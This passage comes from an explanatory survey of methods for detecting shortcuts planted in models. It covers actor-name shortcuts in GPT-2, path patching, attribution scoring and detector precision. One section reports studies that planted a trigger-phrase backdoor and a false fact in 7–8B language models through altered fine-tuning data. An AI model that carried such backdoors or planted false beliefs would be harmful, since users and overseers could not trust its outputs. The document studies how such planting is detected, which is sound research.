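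The user study probably applies in part. A reader can recognize "zeroa" as odd more easily than a slight blur, but most natural artifacts are ordinary words. The nine students who searched for planted words in IMDB reviews knew what kind of feature to look for, as did Adebayo and colleagues' informed group.

### Actor names as weaker shortcuts

A nonsense token that always determines the label in a sixth of the data is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences and replaced actors' names in a few of the 24,862 training reviews, so that one name, such as Morgan Freeman, was associated with positive reviews and another, such as Adam Sandler, with negative ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the reviews.

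To measure the effect, they put each name into test reviews of the opposite sentiment and compared accuracy with the same reviews containing the original name. This table adds the $z$ that a label count would give for a name that occurs only in those training reviews:

| Share of training reviews with the name | Approximate number | Average fall in accuracy (points) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
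| 0.03% | 7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 72 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 240 | 71.6 | 15.5 |

Seventy-two reviews were enough to reduce accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54% when the positive reviews mentioned the "negative" actor. The names that reduced accuracy the most would also be easy to find by counting. A name that occurs 24 times passes an exact test at the corrected threshold that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI, but one that occurs 7 times doesn't.

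The name doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. When 90% of its occurrences had the usual label, accuracy fell by 19.2 points, and at 80% it fell by 9.6, according to the paper's chart. (The text gives 4 points for 80%.)

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible for the shortcut. An attention head is a component that copies information from some tokens to others, and GPT-2 has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. Using path patching, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name, then inserted one component's output from the second run into the first. If this changes the gap between the two labels' scores, the component matters. In the model they studied most closely, head 2 in the last layer had the largest effect, followed by two heads in the layer before it. These heads depended on earlier layers, especially the first,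 which appear to retrieve information about the name.

Copying only this pathway from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching the heads off reduced the average fall from about 30 points to 6 and left accuracy on the original reviews nearly unchanged. These results are strong evidence that the model relies on the shortcut, because they come from intervening on the model itself.

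They also turned the finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). It selects the set $H$ of heads that most affect the gap between the labels and gives token $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_{h\in H}A^h_i\cdot\mathrm{LD}(x_iW^h)$$

where $A^h_i$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token, $x_i$ is the model's representation of the token at that layer, $W^h$ is the matrix the head applies to it, and LD is the resulting change in the gap. HTA and LIME separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did, and HTA left the widest margin between the two groups.

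That test compared only names with names, so it doesn't show how often other words in a review would outrank the planted one. The pathway was also less distinct when fewer names were planted. More components were involved, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head hardly distinguished the planted name from a random one. HTA may also mislead when a model uses context, because the information can accumulate at a later token, such as the final period, and that token would then get the credit.

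### Larger models

Tests on larger models cover parts of this design. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted behaviors in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. One was a backdoor, a trigger phrase that sets off a chosen response. It worked at least 99% of the time in models fine-tuned on the altered data and never in those fine-tuned on clean data. A false fact that replaced Canada with Korea appeared 78% to 80% of the time in the altered-data models and never in the clean-data ones. The paper's method then scores each token in a training example by its influence on the response, using one backward pass per example. The success rates confirm that the planting worked, but they don't measure how highly the method ranks the trigger.

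*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in audio data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's method, which relies on large audio-language models, described three of the four correctly. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the planted sound was wind. It raised no false alarms for models that hadn't learned a shortcut, but with so few planted correlations, the true rates of misses and false alarms could be quite different.

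*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting spurious correlations is still a significant challenge for interpretability methods. It says that sparse autoencoders show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

### From a hit rate to a precision

A method can find most of the planted shortcuts and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 distinct words, of which 50 are planted shortcuts, and a method flags 80% of the shortcuts and 1% of the other words. It finds 40 shortcuts but also flags about 100 other words, so its precision is about 29%.

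In general, if $\pi$ is the share of words that are shortcuts, $s$ the share of shortcuts flagged and $f$ the share of other words flagged, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Real shortcuts flagged | Other words flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| The method flags every shortcut | 50 | 100 | 33% |
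| It flags 0.1% of other words | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| It flags 5% of other words | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| Only 5 words are shortcuts | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Finding every shortcut barely helps, but the false-alarm rate and the number of real shortcuts make a large difference. A test with a planted shortcut mostly measures $s$, and the planted shortcut is stronger than most natural ones. The test can't measure $\pi$ because the experimenter decides how many shortcuts to plant.

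Researchers could estimate $f$ by also planting many decoys, which are words inserted equally often under every label. If a method flags none of 100 decoys, $f$ could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. In the example, that would mean about 300 false alarms and a precision of 12%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 decoys with none flagged.

A second check can raise precision considerably. If it passes 80% of the real shortcuts and 5% of the other words, the list of 140 shrinks to 32 shortcuts and 5 other words, a precision of about 87%. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but often they don't, because a legitimate cue such as "terrible" can pass both.

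Legitimate words like this are the main reason that results from planted shortcuts don't carry over to natural data. "Zeroa" has no meaning, so a model that relies on it is using a shortcut. In a natural dataset, an attribution method that correctly ranks the words a sentiment model relies on will put words of praise and complaint at the top. It could score 1.00 in Bastings and colleagues' test and still produce a list with hardly any shortcuts, as the attention ranking for SST-2 did.
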